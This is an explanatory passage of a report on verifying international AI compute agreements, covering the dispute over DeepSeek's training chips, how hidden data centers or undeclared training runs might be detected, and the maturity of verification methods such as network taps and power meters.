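Political will is the largest gap. Harack and colleagues write that without it, AI computations "will remain largely unverifiable." In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) list mistrust among the obstacles even to the incident channel, which would require much less of either country than inspections. Some of the pressure to go beyond such a channel comes from industry. The newsletter amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on July 28, 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing frontier development.

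Many of those tools don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around both the features in chips and the devices attached to them until research makes substantial progress. They counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one prominent family of verification hardware, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Deployment would cost far more. Precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every AI chip. If existing chips proved too insecure to use, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion at the prices they cite.

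The advocates also accept that inspectors would miss some chips. Most of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe can't rule out small projects, and the researchers acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. As factories make more and better chips and developers find more efficient algorithms, the same violation takes fewer chips each year and becomes easier to hide. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement could permanently keep a particular capability out of reach. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. If governments needed longer, they could limit chip production and perhaps also the computing-heavy experiments that lead to better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues' proposed restrictions on dangerous AI research would do.

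## What the dispute over DeepSeek's training compute shows

Outsiders have probably tried harder to count DeepSeek's chips than those of any other Chinese developer. The hedge fund High-Flyer spun off the Hangzhou lab in 2023, and the two companies still share hardware. Since early 2025, analysts, journalists, a congressional committee and American officials have argued about how many chips DeepSeek has, which kinds they are and how it got them. None of them had a right to enter its data centers, so the dispute gives some idea of what a verifier could learn about a rival's compute without inspections.

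### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days. DeepSeek spent most of the rest teaching the model to handle longer documents. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

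The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted exports of the H100 in October 2022. It does arithmetic just as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Nvidia could lawfully sell it to Chinese customers until October 2023, when the United States extended the restrictions to cover it.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an extension of V3 that reasons through problems step by step, and the $5.6 million figure became famous. Many commentators took it as proof that export controls had failed and that nobody needed huge numbers of advanced chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputed the second conclusion in his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*. He pointed out that DeepSeek's figure covered one successful run, while the hundreds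 of millions of dollars that people attributed to American firms covered much more. DeepSeek had left out the hundreds of experiments that made the run possible. Buying the 2,048 chips used for the run would also have cost about $61 million, at $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100.

### Checking the figures for the run

Anyone can check whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each fragment of text. In V3's case that is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments, so by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per fragment the run took:

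6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The declared 2.788 million hours are about 10^10 seconds, so each chip must have averaged 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP a second. That is about 33 percent of an H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the usual precision for training, which is unremarkable. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1, which works out at about 35 percent of peak speed. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, so it could have reached its average with a smaller share of the chip's peak speed.

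DeepSeek's claim about the run is therefore plausible, and no secret cluster is needed to explain it. Others reached the same view in different ways. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s but calculated that the company's methods would achieve the reported efficiency on that hardware. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow connections between them. Engineers with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to develop these improvements.

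This check would expose only a gross understatement of the compute used. Outsiders can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to trust the company's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. DeepSeek could have used somewhat more text than it said and the numbers would still fit. A claim of 200,000 chip-hours would not have been credible, because a run of this size would need more than 900,000 even at full 16-bit speed. Outsiders also can't work out from V3 what other chips DeepSeek had.

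### From 2,048 chips to 50,000

The argument about those other chips began in January 2025, when Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. He said DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of export controls, but he offered no evidence for either claim.

At the end of the month the research firm SemiAnalysis published an estimate that sounded similar but meant something different. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100". They believed that about 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s. The others were H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the H800 ban, and DeepSeek had many of these on order. Allen gives SemiAnalysis's fuller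 breakdown, which adds 10,000 older A100s. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions. Converting these numbers into H100-equivalents shows how much the mixture matters:

| Chip | Estimated number | Computing power relative to an H100 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 3,200 |

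The 50,000 Hopper chips were equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, or about half of what Wang alleged. If the H20s had not yet arrived, the total was 20,000.

The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4 percent of the 50,000 Hopper chips, but about 8 percent of their computing power. Running together for ninety days, all 50,000 could deliver about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twenty times what V3 took. DeepSeek would have had trouble doing this, since the chips were in several places and also served its customers and High-Flyer's traders. But a verifier who accepted every number in the V3 report would have learned very little about what DeepSeek could train next.

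Patel and colleagues also put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. The first figure is nearly 300 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, but both could be right, because DeepSeek estimated the rent for a single training run, whereas SemiAnalysis counted years of purchases by two companies, partly for trading. The cost of developing V3, which DeepSeek has not published, must lie between the two figures because it includes a share of the research costs.

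Several prominent people then repeated the SemiAnalysis estimate, which made it look better supported than it was. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, cited the figure of 50,000 Hopper chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), but warned that "we can't be certain it is true". He valued the chips at about $1 billion and guessed that their number was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. According to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, he thought that some predated the restrictions, others had come through gaps in the rules and some might have come through unofficial channels. Allen also cited the estimate, noting that it relied on anonymous industry sources.

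In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips whose export to China was restricted. The fact that a chip was restricted in 2025 didn't show that anyone had broken the law to get it. The H800 had been legal to buy for a year before it was restricted, and Washington had only just restricted the H20. Only the H100s would clearly show a violation, since Nvidia could never legally sell them to China.

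In June, American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls took effect, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Neither side published evidence, and the officials did not say how many H100s DeepSeek had obtained.

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 in September 2025, in a paper in *Nature*. Patel and colleagues had suggested that DeepSeek was keeping R1's compute quiet because the figure would reveal how many chips it had, but the published figure was small. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train a preliminary version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself, and that preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.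 Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this is on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model.

R1's figures have the same gap as V3's. DeepSeek disclosed that it had first tested its methods on a smaller model using A100s, but the H800 runs and the data account for the full $294,000, so that figure can't include the earlier work. Reuters described this as the company's first acknowledgment that it owned A100s, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already mentioned a cluster of 10,000, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs*.

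### The chips behind V4

The next dispute was about Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand of them. Bloomberg's summary of the story, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), said that smugglers installed the chips in data centers in countries that permitted their sale and, after they passed inspection by server-equipment companies, dismantled them and shipped them to China. The Information had six unnamed sources, and Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

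In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips before releasing the model but would not say how the government knew this, according to the Reuters report published by Arab News.

DeepSeek launched a preview of its V4 model in April, in a larger Pro version and a smaller Flash version. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, it did not disclose which processors it had trained them on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes testing one speed-up technique on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which shows only that DeepSeek had access to both. Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this. Hugging Face's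 *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a 2026 survey of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's site, found no mention of Huawei hardware in DeepSeek's documentation of its training.

The first public technical evidence came in November, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Will DePue. Before training starts, a program fills a model with random numbers. Their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of it survive training. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of random seeds and chip layouts for ones that reproduced the traces in published models. V4-Flash matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched ones with 152. DePue then reproduced the V4-Flash match on a physical Blackwell. The method gave the right answer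 for all 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used. A search that large should produce chance matches of about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest match for each of the six models DePue linked to Blackwell was at least 49 standard deviations.

That is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek did all the training on them, because the pattern identifies only the chip that produced the starting numbers. Huawei's claim about V4-Flash could also be true. DePue acknowledges that the method can't reveal where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

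The method can't settle the original dispute either, because V3 matches the Hopper generation but H800s and H100s leave the same pattern. It also works only on published models, and a covert project would keep its model secret. Now that developers know about the trace, they could presumably avoid leaving it by generating the starting numbers on another chip.

### How each side can read the case

A verification skeptic can point out that outsiders did poorly at estimating DeepSeek's compute. In early 2025 their estimates of its stock ranged from about 20,000 H100e to 50,000. The difference, 30,000 H100e, is almost enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. If a treaty had capped training at that level, outside estimates could not have shown whether DeepSeek was able to break the cap. A covert project would also be harder to assess than DeepSeek, which publishes its models, describes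 its methods in detail and, according to Patel and colleagues, boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips.

A verification advocate can reply that the dispute went on because no outsider had the right to inspect DeepSeek's chips. An on-site inspector can tell an H100 from an H800, which no analysis of the finished model can do, and can easily tell 20,000 chips from 50,000. DeepSeek also never said that 2,048 chips were all it had. Much of the apparent contradiction came from people comparing the chips used for one training run with all the chips the company had.

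The advocate's reading fits the 2025 argument better, but only for sites that inspectors know about. If The Information's story is accurate, it also shows how a single inspection can fail, since the chips were moved afterward. Treaty inspectors would need to keep monitoring the sites, with cameras or repeated chip counts.

American intelligence may have done better than the public analysts. The official who spoke to Reuters named the right generation of chip nine months before DePue published his evidence. But the official gave no proof, so another government would have had no more reason to believe this accusation than the still unconfirmed one about "large volumes" of H100s.

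The University of Virginia researchers suggest looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead of working backward from a model to its hardware. This would help estimate the number of chips more than identify their type, since an H800 draws about as much power as an H100. It would also work better for large clusters than for one the size of V3's, whose 2,048 chips would have needed around 3 megawatts, less than many factories use.

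### Which objections the case supports

The dispute supports the objection that China could hide chips more than the objections that it could hide data centers or improve its algorithms invisibly. After two years of scrutiny, there is still no agreed count of DeepSeek's chips, and the company apparently used thousands of Blackwells that Nvidia could not legally ship to China. DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 of them, with a range of 750 to 6,000. These chips may have been outside China, though, since Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. One company's stock is also not enough to estimate how many smuggled chips the whole country holds.

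The case gives some support to the objection about algorithms. V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 with about an eleventh of the chip-hours, mainly because DeepSeek used 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text where Meta used 405 billion. Both developers ran their chips at about a third of peak speed, so harder use of the chips doesn't explain the difference. The comparison with Llama makes DeepSeek's advance look larger than it was, because Meta had chosen not to use a mixture of experts, an already well-known design. Allen says that American firms already had some of DeepSeek's improvements and had kept them private, and Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

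Researchers at the University of Virginia think DeepSeek probably also used distillation from a strong model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If so, some of DeepSeek's savings depended on compute that an American company had already paid for, and a country cut off from foreign models could not repeat those savings.

The gains have continued. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per fragment and was trained on 33 trillion fragments, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In September 2026 DeepSeek introduced a smaller model that uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per fragment, depending on how it runs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base version performs on par with V4-Pro's. Each fragment of training text therefore takes a third of the arithmetic or less. Whether the whole run took less compute depends on how much text DeepSeek used.

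These figures weaken the case for a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the level in the EU's AI Act. V3 used a third of that amount. V4-Pro's pre-training used 3 percent less than the threshold, although later stages of training may have taken the total over it. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best American models at reasoning. So a developer could have come close to the frontier while obeying, or very nearly obeying, a cap at that level. This would be a problem with the limit, since inspectors could have measured the compute perfectly and found no serious breach. The progress was not secret either, because DeepSeek published its methods.

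The dispute provides very little support for the objection about hidden data centers. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek concealed a large site. If the American official was right about Inner Mongolia, intelligence agencies found a cluster of a few thousand illegal chips, and if the official was wrong, the claim is not evidence about whether data centers can be hidden.

### Export controls and agreements

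DeepSeek had no obligation to tell the US government anything. American export controls bind the companies that sell and ship chips, and China never agreed to them. As Allen explains, admitting to using H100s would have meant confessing to activity that was illegal under American law, so DeepSeek had a reason to stay quiet whether or not it had used them for anything dangerous.

An agreement could change this if it required China and the United States to register their chips and barred each from punishing the other for how it had obtained them. DeepSeek could then declare its H100s safely, and failing to declare them would be a breach. Inspectors who found an unregistered cluster could establish a breach without working out who had smuggled the chips or what they were computing. American officials might dislike such an amnesty because it would reward smuggling, but without one a Chinese company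 would have a strong reason to leave smuggled chips off the register.

A treaty would also cover different things from export controls. The investor Stephen Wu says in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it." A customer in Shenzhen can use chips in Malaysia remotely without anyone breaking those rules. A treaty could count rented chips toward the total of the country whose companies use them, if the host countries cooperated. Much of what looks like evasion under export controls would then be ordinary declared computing.

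The comparison is less reassuring about a government that intends to cheat. Registration makes it safe for a company that only wants to build products to disclose its chips, but a covert project would still have its original reason to hide them, and a cap would add another. Unlike DeepSeek, a state can also order employees to keep quiet, disguise purchases and do without customers. DeepSeek wanted the world to see its work, and most of what outsiders know about its compute comes from what it chose to publish.

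## Could a data center, or a forbidden run inside one, be hidden?

A covert project would not publish its models as DeepSeek does, but it would still need somewhere to run its chips. It could build a data center that inspectors don't know about or misuse a declared one.

### What gives a data center away

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center needs a big power supply and a cooling system to match. Much of that equipment usually sits outdoors. *Methodology*, a guide to how the research organization Epoch AI maps data centers, lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts can also estimate a site's power use from its fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with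 two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

A data center's construction is often easier to see than its operation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new buildings, and large sites grow in stages over months or years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. An inspectorate could check a government's declarations against images in the same way.

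A satellite photograph can't show what chips are inside a building, and sometimes it doesn't even show the cooling. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything, so a state that was trying could presumably do at least as well.

Infrared images may help find concealed data centers, because heat is hard to mask. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls them particularly promising for this purpose. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, says its pictures of an American data center show which substations and cooling systems are under load. That would help an analyst tell a working site from an empty building.

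Water can carry the heat away, though. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculated that thermal satellites would probably miss even a 150 to 200 megawatt cluster on the seabed in most open coastal water. They still consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables, and analysts can track those ships. Repairs would be even more of a problem. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

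Teague and colleagues think an ordinary industrial building would be a much easier disguise, since equipment can arrive in normal shipments and staff can come and go without raising suspicion. Inspectors would need records and informants as well as images to detect a data center hidden this way.

A data center draws roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after hours. Inspectors could therefore use grid records to list suspicious customers, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock. The state owns China's main grid companies, so inspectors would want their own meters or some other check on the records.

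In a supplier audit, inspectors could ask the makers of chillers, transformers, generators and network switches where their products went, and look for large orders that match no declared site. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs and banking records for similar clues, but a buyer could use shell companies to hide its purchases. The more of its own equipment a country makes, the more these audits depend on its cooperation.

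Builders, technicians and neighbors may also know about a hidden data center or a forbidden run. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information brings in. In 2018 the commission awarded $83 million to three people whose information had led to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation would take a much greater risk, and the government could simply keep its staff away from inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person, so that employees don't have to come forward on their own.

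To confirm a suspicion raised by any of these methods, inspectors would need the right to make a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site the other side has not declared. A data center is hard to clear out quickly. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 of the usual eight-chip servers, and even if someone trucked the servers away, the transformers and chillers would stay behind. But governments may hesitate to use this right. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, and no member requested one in the first 25 years.

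### How detection depends on size

Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a way to convert chips into electricity. An H100 can draw 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch multiplies that by 1.82 for the rest of the server and the network, then by 1.14 for cooling and other losses:

0.7 × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 1.45 kilowatts per chip

A site with 100,000 H100s therefore draws about 145 megawatts, as much as about 110,000 American homes. Teague and colleagues estimate 150 megawatts for the same number of chips. A site with 10,000 draws 14.5 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory.

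| H100s at the site | Power | Most it could train with in 90 days | Outward signs if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 MW | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Large substation, many rows of cooling units and generators |
| 10,000 | 14.5 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1.45 MW | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
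| 100 | 0.15 MW | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

The descriptions of the three smaller sites come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which tries to find the size at which each detection method stops working. According to the paper, cooling is such a useful clue at 10,000 chips because that many chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips no longer needs cooling towers, which leaves an analyst with little evidence.

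Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts. Their conclusion rests on one test, in which an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above that size and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100s because they allow only about 1 kilowatt per chip. At Epoch's figure of 1.45 kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts would power about 6,900. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch assumes that this efficiency will keep improving by 26 percent a year, so in three years 10 megawatts could support twice as much computing.

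Satellites could help enforce a cap on training runs much more easily at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^25. A ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP at one site needs 32,000 H100s and 46 megawatts, well above the threshold for satellite detection. A run of 10^25 needs 3,200 chips and less than 5 megawatts, so satellites might miss even an undisguised building. Splitting a larger run among several sites could also bring each site below that threshold.

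Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. A cap of 10^26 would require much stronger assurance than this.

As the sites get smaller, inspectors would also have more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount because data on China are poor. Inspectors could visit all of those. The same researchers put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and a disguised site might not be on any list of data centers. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on tracking chips from the factory and less on searching for secret buildings.

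### What open maps of China have found and missed

Public maps of Chinese data centers have large gaps. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that draws on Epoch's data, shows 86 sites, only three of them Chinese. Globaia attributes this imbalance to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of where companies are building.

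The maps do include some major Chinese sites. The Federation of American Scientists uses a 2024 image of Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, north of Beijing, to show what a main data hall looks like from above. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a report from November 2026 on Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Government documents can also help. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) reviewed those from Xinjiang, in China's far west, and found references to American and Taiwanese technology across the region's data center projects.

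The gaps don't show that China is good at hiding data centers, because Epoch learns of most sites from announcements, news reports and existing databases before looking for them in satellite images. It often confirms the details with building and air-quality permits, which many American local governments put online. This method works best on companies that want publicity in countries that publish records, so it would do badly against a covert project. A government could search a whole country systematically with its own satellites, intercepts and spies, but its results would be secret. We therefore can't tell from the public maps how much American intelligence would miss.

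### Two secret uranium plants

Governments' searches for nuclear sites offer some evidence. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Western officials said they had been following the project for years. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently after learning that they had discovered it. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none was running. Iran didn't start enriching uranium there for another two years, and by then inspectors were visiting.

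North Korea hid a uranium enrichment plant more successfully. In November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall that his hosts said contained 2,000 working centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear complex, which foreign analysts had photographed from space for decades. North Korea had installed the centrifuges in an existing building after expelling international inspectors in April 2009. Other governments had long suspected an enrichment program, but none had publicly identified the plant before Hecker saw it.

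Iran had to dig tunnels, while North Korea only had to refit a building, which supports Teague and colleagues' view that ordinary industrial buildings are the better disguise. A data center would be harder to hide than a centrifuge hall because 10,000 chips use far more electricity than 2,000 centrifuges. But it would also blend in more easily, because the world has thousands of legitimate data centers and very few legitimate enrichment plants, so an analyst who recognizes a data center in satellite images still has to find out whether it was declared.

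### Accounting for chip-hours at declared sites

Inspectors at a declared site know how many chips it has, so they can calculate how much computing it could have done, measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Ten thousand H100s can provide 21.6 million chip-hours in ninety days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 6.9 million. If inspectors can confirm that permitted work used more than 14.7 million chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run of that size.

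Verifiers would have to confirm about 68 percent of the hours at this site. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to confirm about 97 percent, because the same run is a much smaller share of the total. Large declared sites are easy to find, but a modest run is easier to hide inside them.

The operator supplies the list of jobs and might lie, for example by overstating how long a permitted job took and using the extra time for a forbidden one. Inspectors can check the list against the traffic between chips. In a large training run, the chips work on different pieces of text but adjust the same model, so they have to exchange results constantly.

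Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes how inspectors could use this traffic without reading all of it:

1. A network tap copies the data passing between the servers and calculates a hash of each piece. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
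2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, which may contain trade secrets.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside an isolated computer system at the site.
4. That system repeats the declared calculation and checks that it gives the same results.
5. Only an answer in a format agreed beforehand, such as whether the work matched the declaration, leaves the system.

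The operator doesn't know which records the inspectors will choose and can't rewrite them afterward, because they would no longer match the hashes. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors check n records. The chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 5 percent are false, 100 checks have a 99.4 percent chance of exposing the fraud. If only 1 percent are false, the chance falls to 63 percent, and the inspectors would need about 500 checks to raise it above 99 percent.

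This works only if the taps capture all the traffic, so inspectors would also have to guard the cables. Cankaya also points out that a failed check doesn't prove cheating, because it might come from a faulty chip or a bug in the inspectors' software. If a cheater could always blame a malfunction, the checks would deter nobody, but treating every malfunction as a breach would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for false alarms first and agree on how to investigate a failed check.

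A cruder approach would make large training runs impractical at sites that exist only to run finished models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger exchanges of data needed for training. Inspectors would not have to look at any code. The method would not help at a site where the agreement permits large training runs.

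*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, focuses on the data leaving a data center. All traffic would pass through the inspectors' device, and the operator would sometimes have to show that a permitted calculation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less other information the outputs could carry. An operator might still train a forbidden model inside, but would have trouble getting it out or using it remotely.

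Inspectors could use tamper-resistant hardware beside each AI chip to detect undeclared runs. In one design, a secure processor saves snapshots of the chip's memory, and an enclosure around both destroys the chip if it detects interference. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the declared jobs. Snapshots from an undeclared run would match none of them.

### What a power meter adds

Network taps and secure processors have to work inside equipment that the operator controls, but a power meter on the supply cable does not. Two studies from late 2026 measured how much such a meter could contribute to verification.

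Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a regular pattern that training produces in power use. During training, chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Answering users' questions produces no such regular pattern. The pace of training drifts as parts slow down or heat up, so the researchers used a technique from sonar that tracks a tone through noise as its pitch changes.

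On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. That false alarm rate would be too high in practice, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. A full day of readings allowed a much stricter test, which wrongly flagged only one innocent run in a thousand. The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. With a day of readings, the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result.

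These results are encouraging but don't come from a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that the forbidden run was the site's main activity. A small forbidden run alongside a large permitted one would be harder to pick out. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms.

The same three researchers were less successful at using a meter to measure how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), they point out that the energy needed for an operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage. Imagine that honest work could plausibly take anywhere from 8 to 10 units of energy per operation. An operator who does 100 declared operations as cheaply as possible uses 800 units, but inspectors have to accept a reading of up to 1,000. The other 200 would pay for 25 hidden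 operations at 8 units each. More generally, and leaving aside uncertainty about cooling and idle power:

hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100s that, in the worst case, a power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. This was an upper bound, but a schedule they designed to evade detection by the power meter hid at least 41 percent.

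When they assumed that inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, along with other restrictions, the bound fell as low as 5.9 percent. If that percentage also applied to H100s, a site with 100,000 of them could hide at most about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. That would rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP but not several runs of 10^25. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the same percentage would rule out even one run of 10^25.

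### What is ready

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief lists the amount, allocation and location of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. Amount and location are easier to verify than allocation because people can count chips. Most methods for checking what the chips are doing are still only designs.

| Method | Current state | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
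| Chip counts and cameras | Usable now | Access to the sites |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Design using existing technology | Minor modifications, and inspectors on site |
| Network taps with hashed records | Design using parts already on sale | A complete system, and attempts to defeat it |
| Re-running samples | Design | A secure cluster that both sides trust, and ways to spot data made to fool the check |
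| Power meters | Meters exist; software tested on simulated data | Trials at real data centers |
| Secure processor and enclosure | Design | Under two years of development for one version, then installation |
| Security features inside AI chips | Some chips have them | Protection against attack by states; new designs would take years to spread |

The shorter timetables call for caution. The two-year estimate comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which dates from November 2024 and assumes strong political support that governments have not provided. Cankaya's figure of weeks or months for installing the network taps is a design requirement, not a forecast. Cankaya's paper is also a draft, and Cankaya asks engineers to find mistakes in it.

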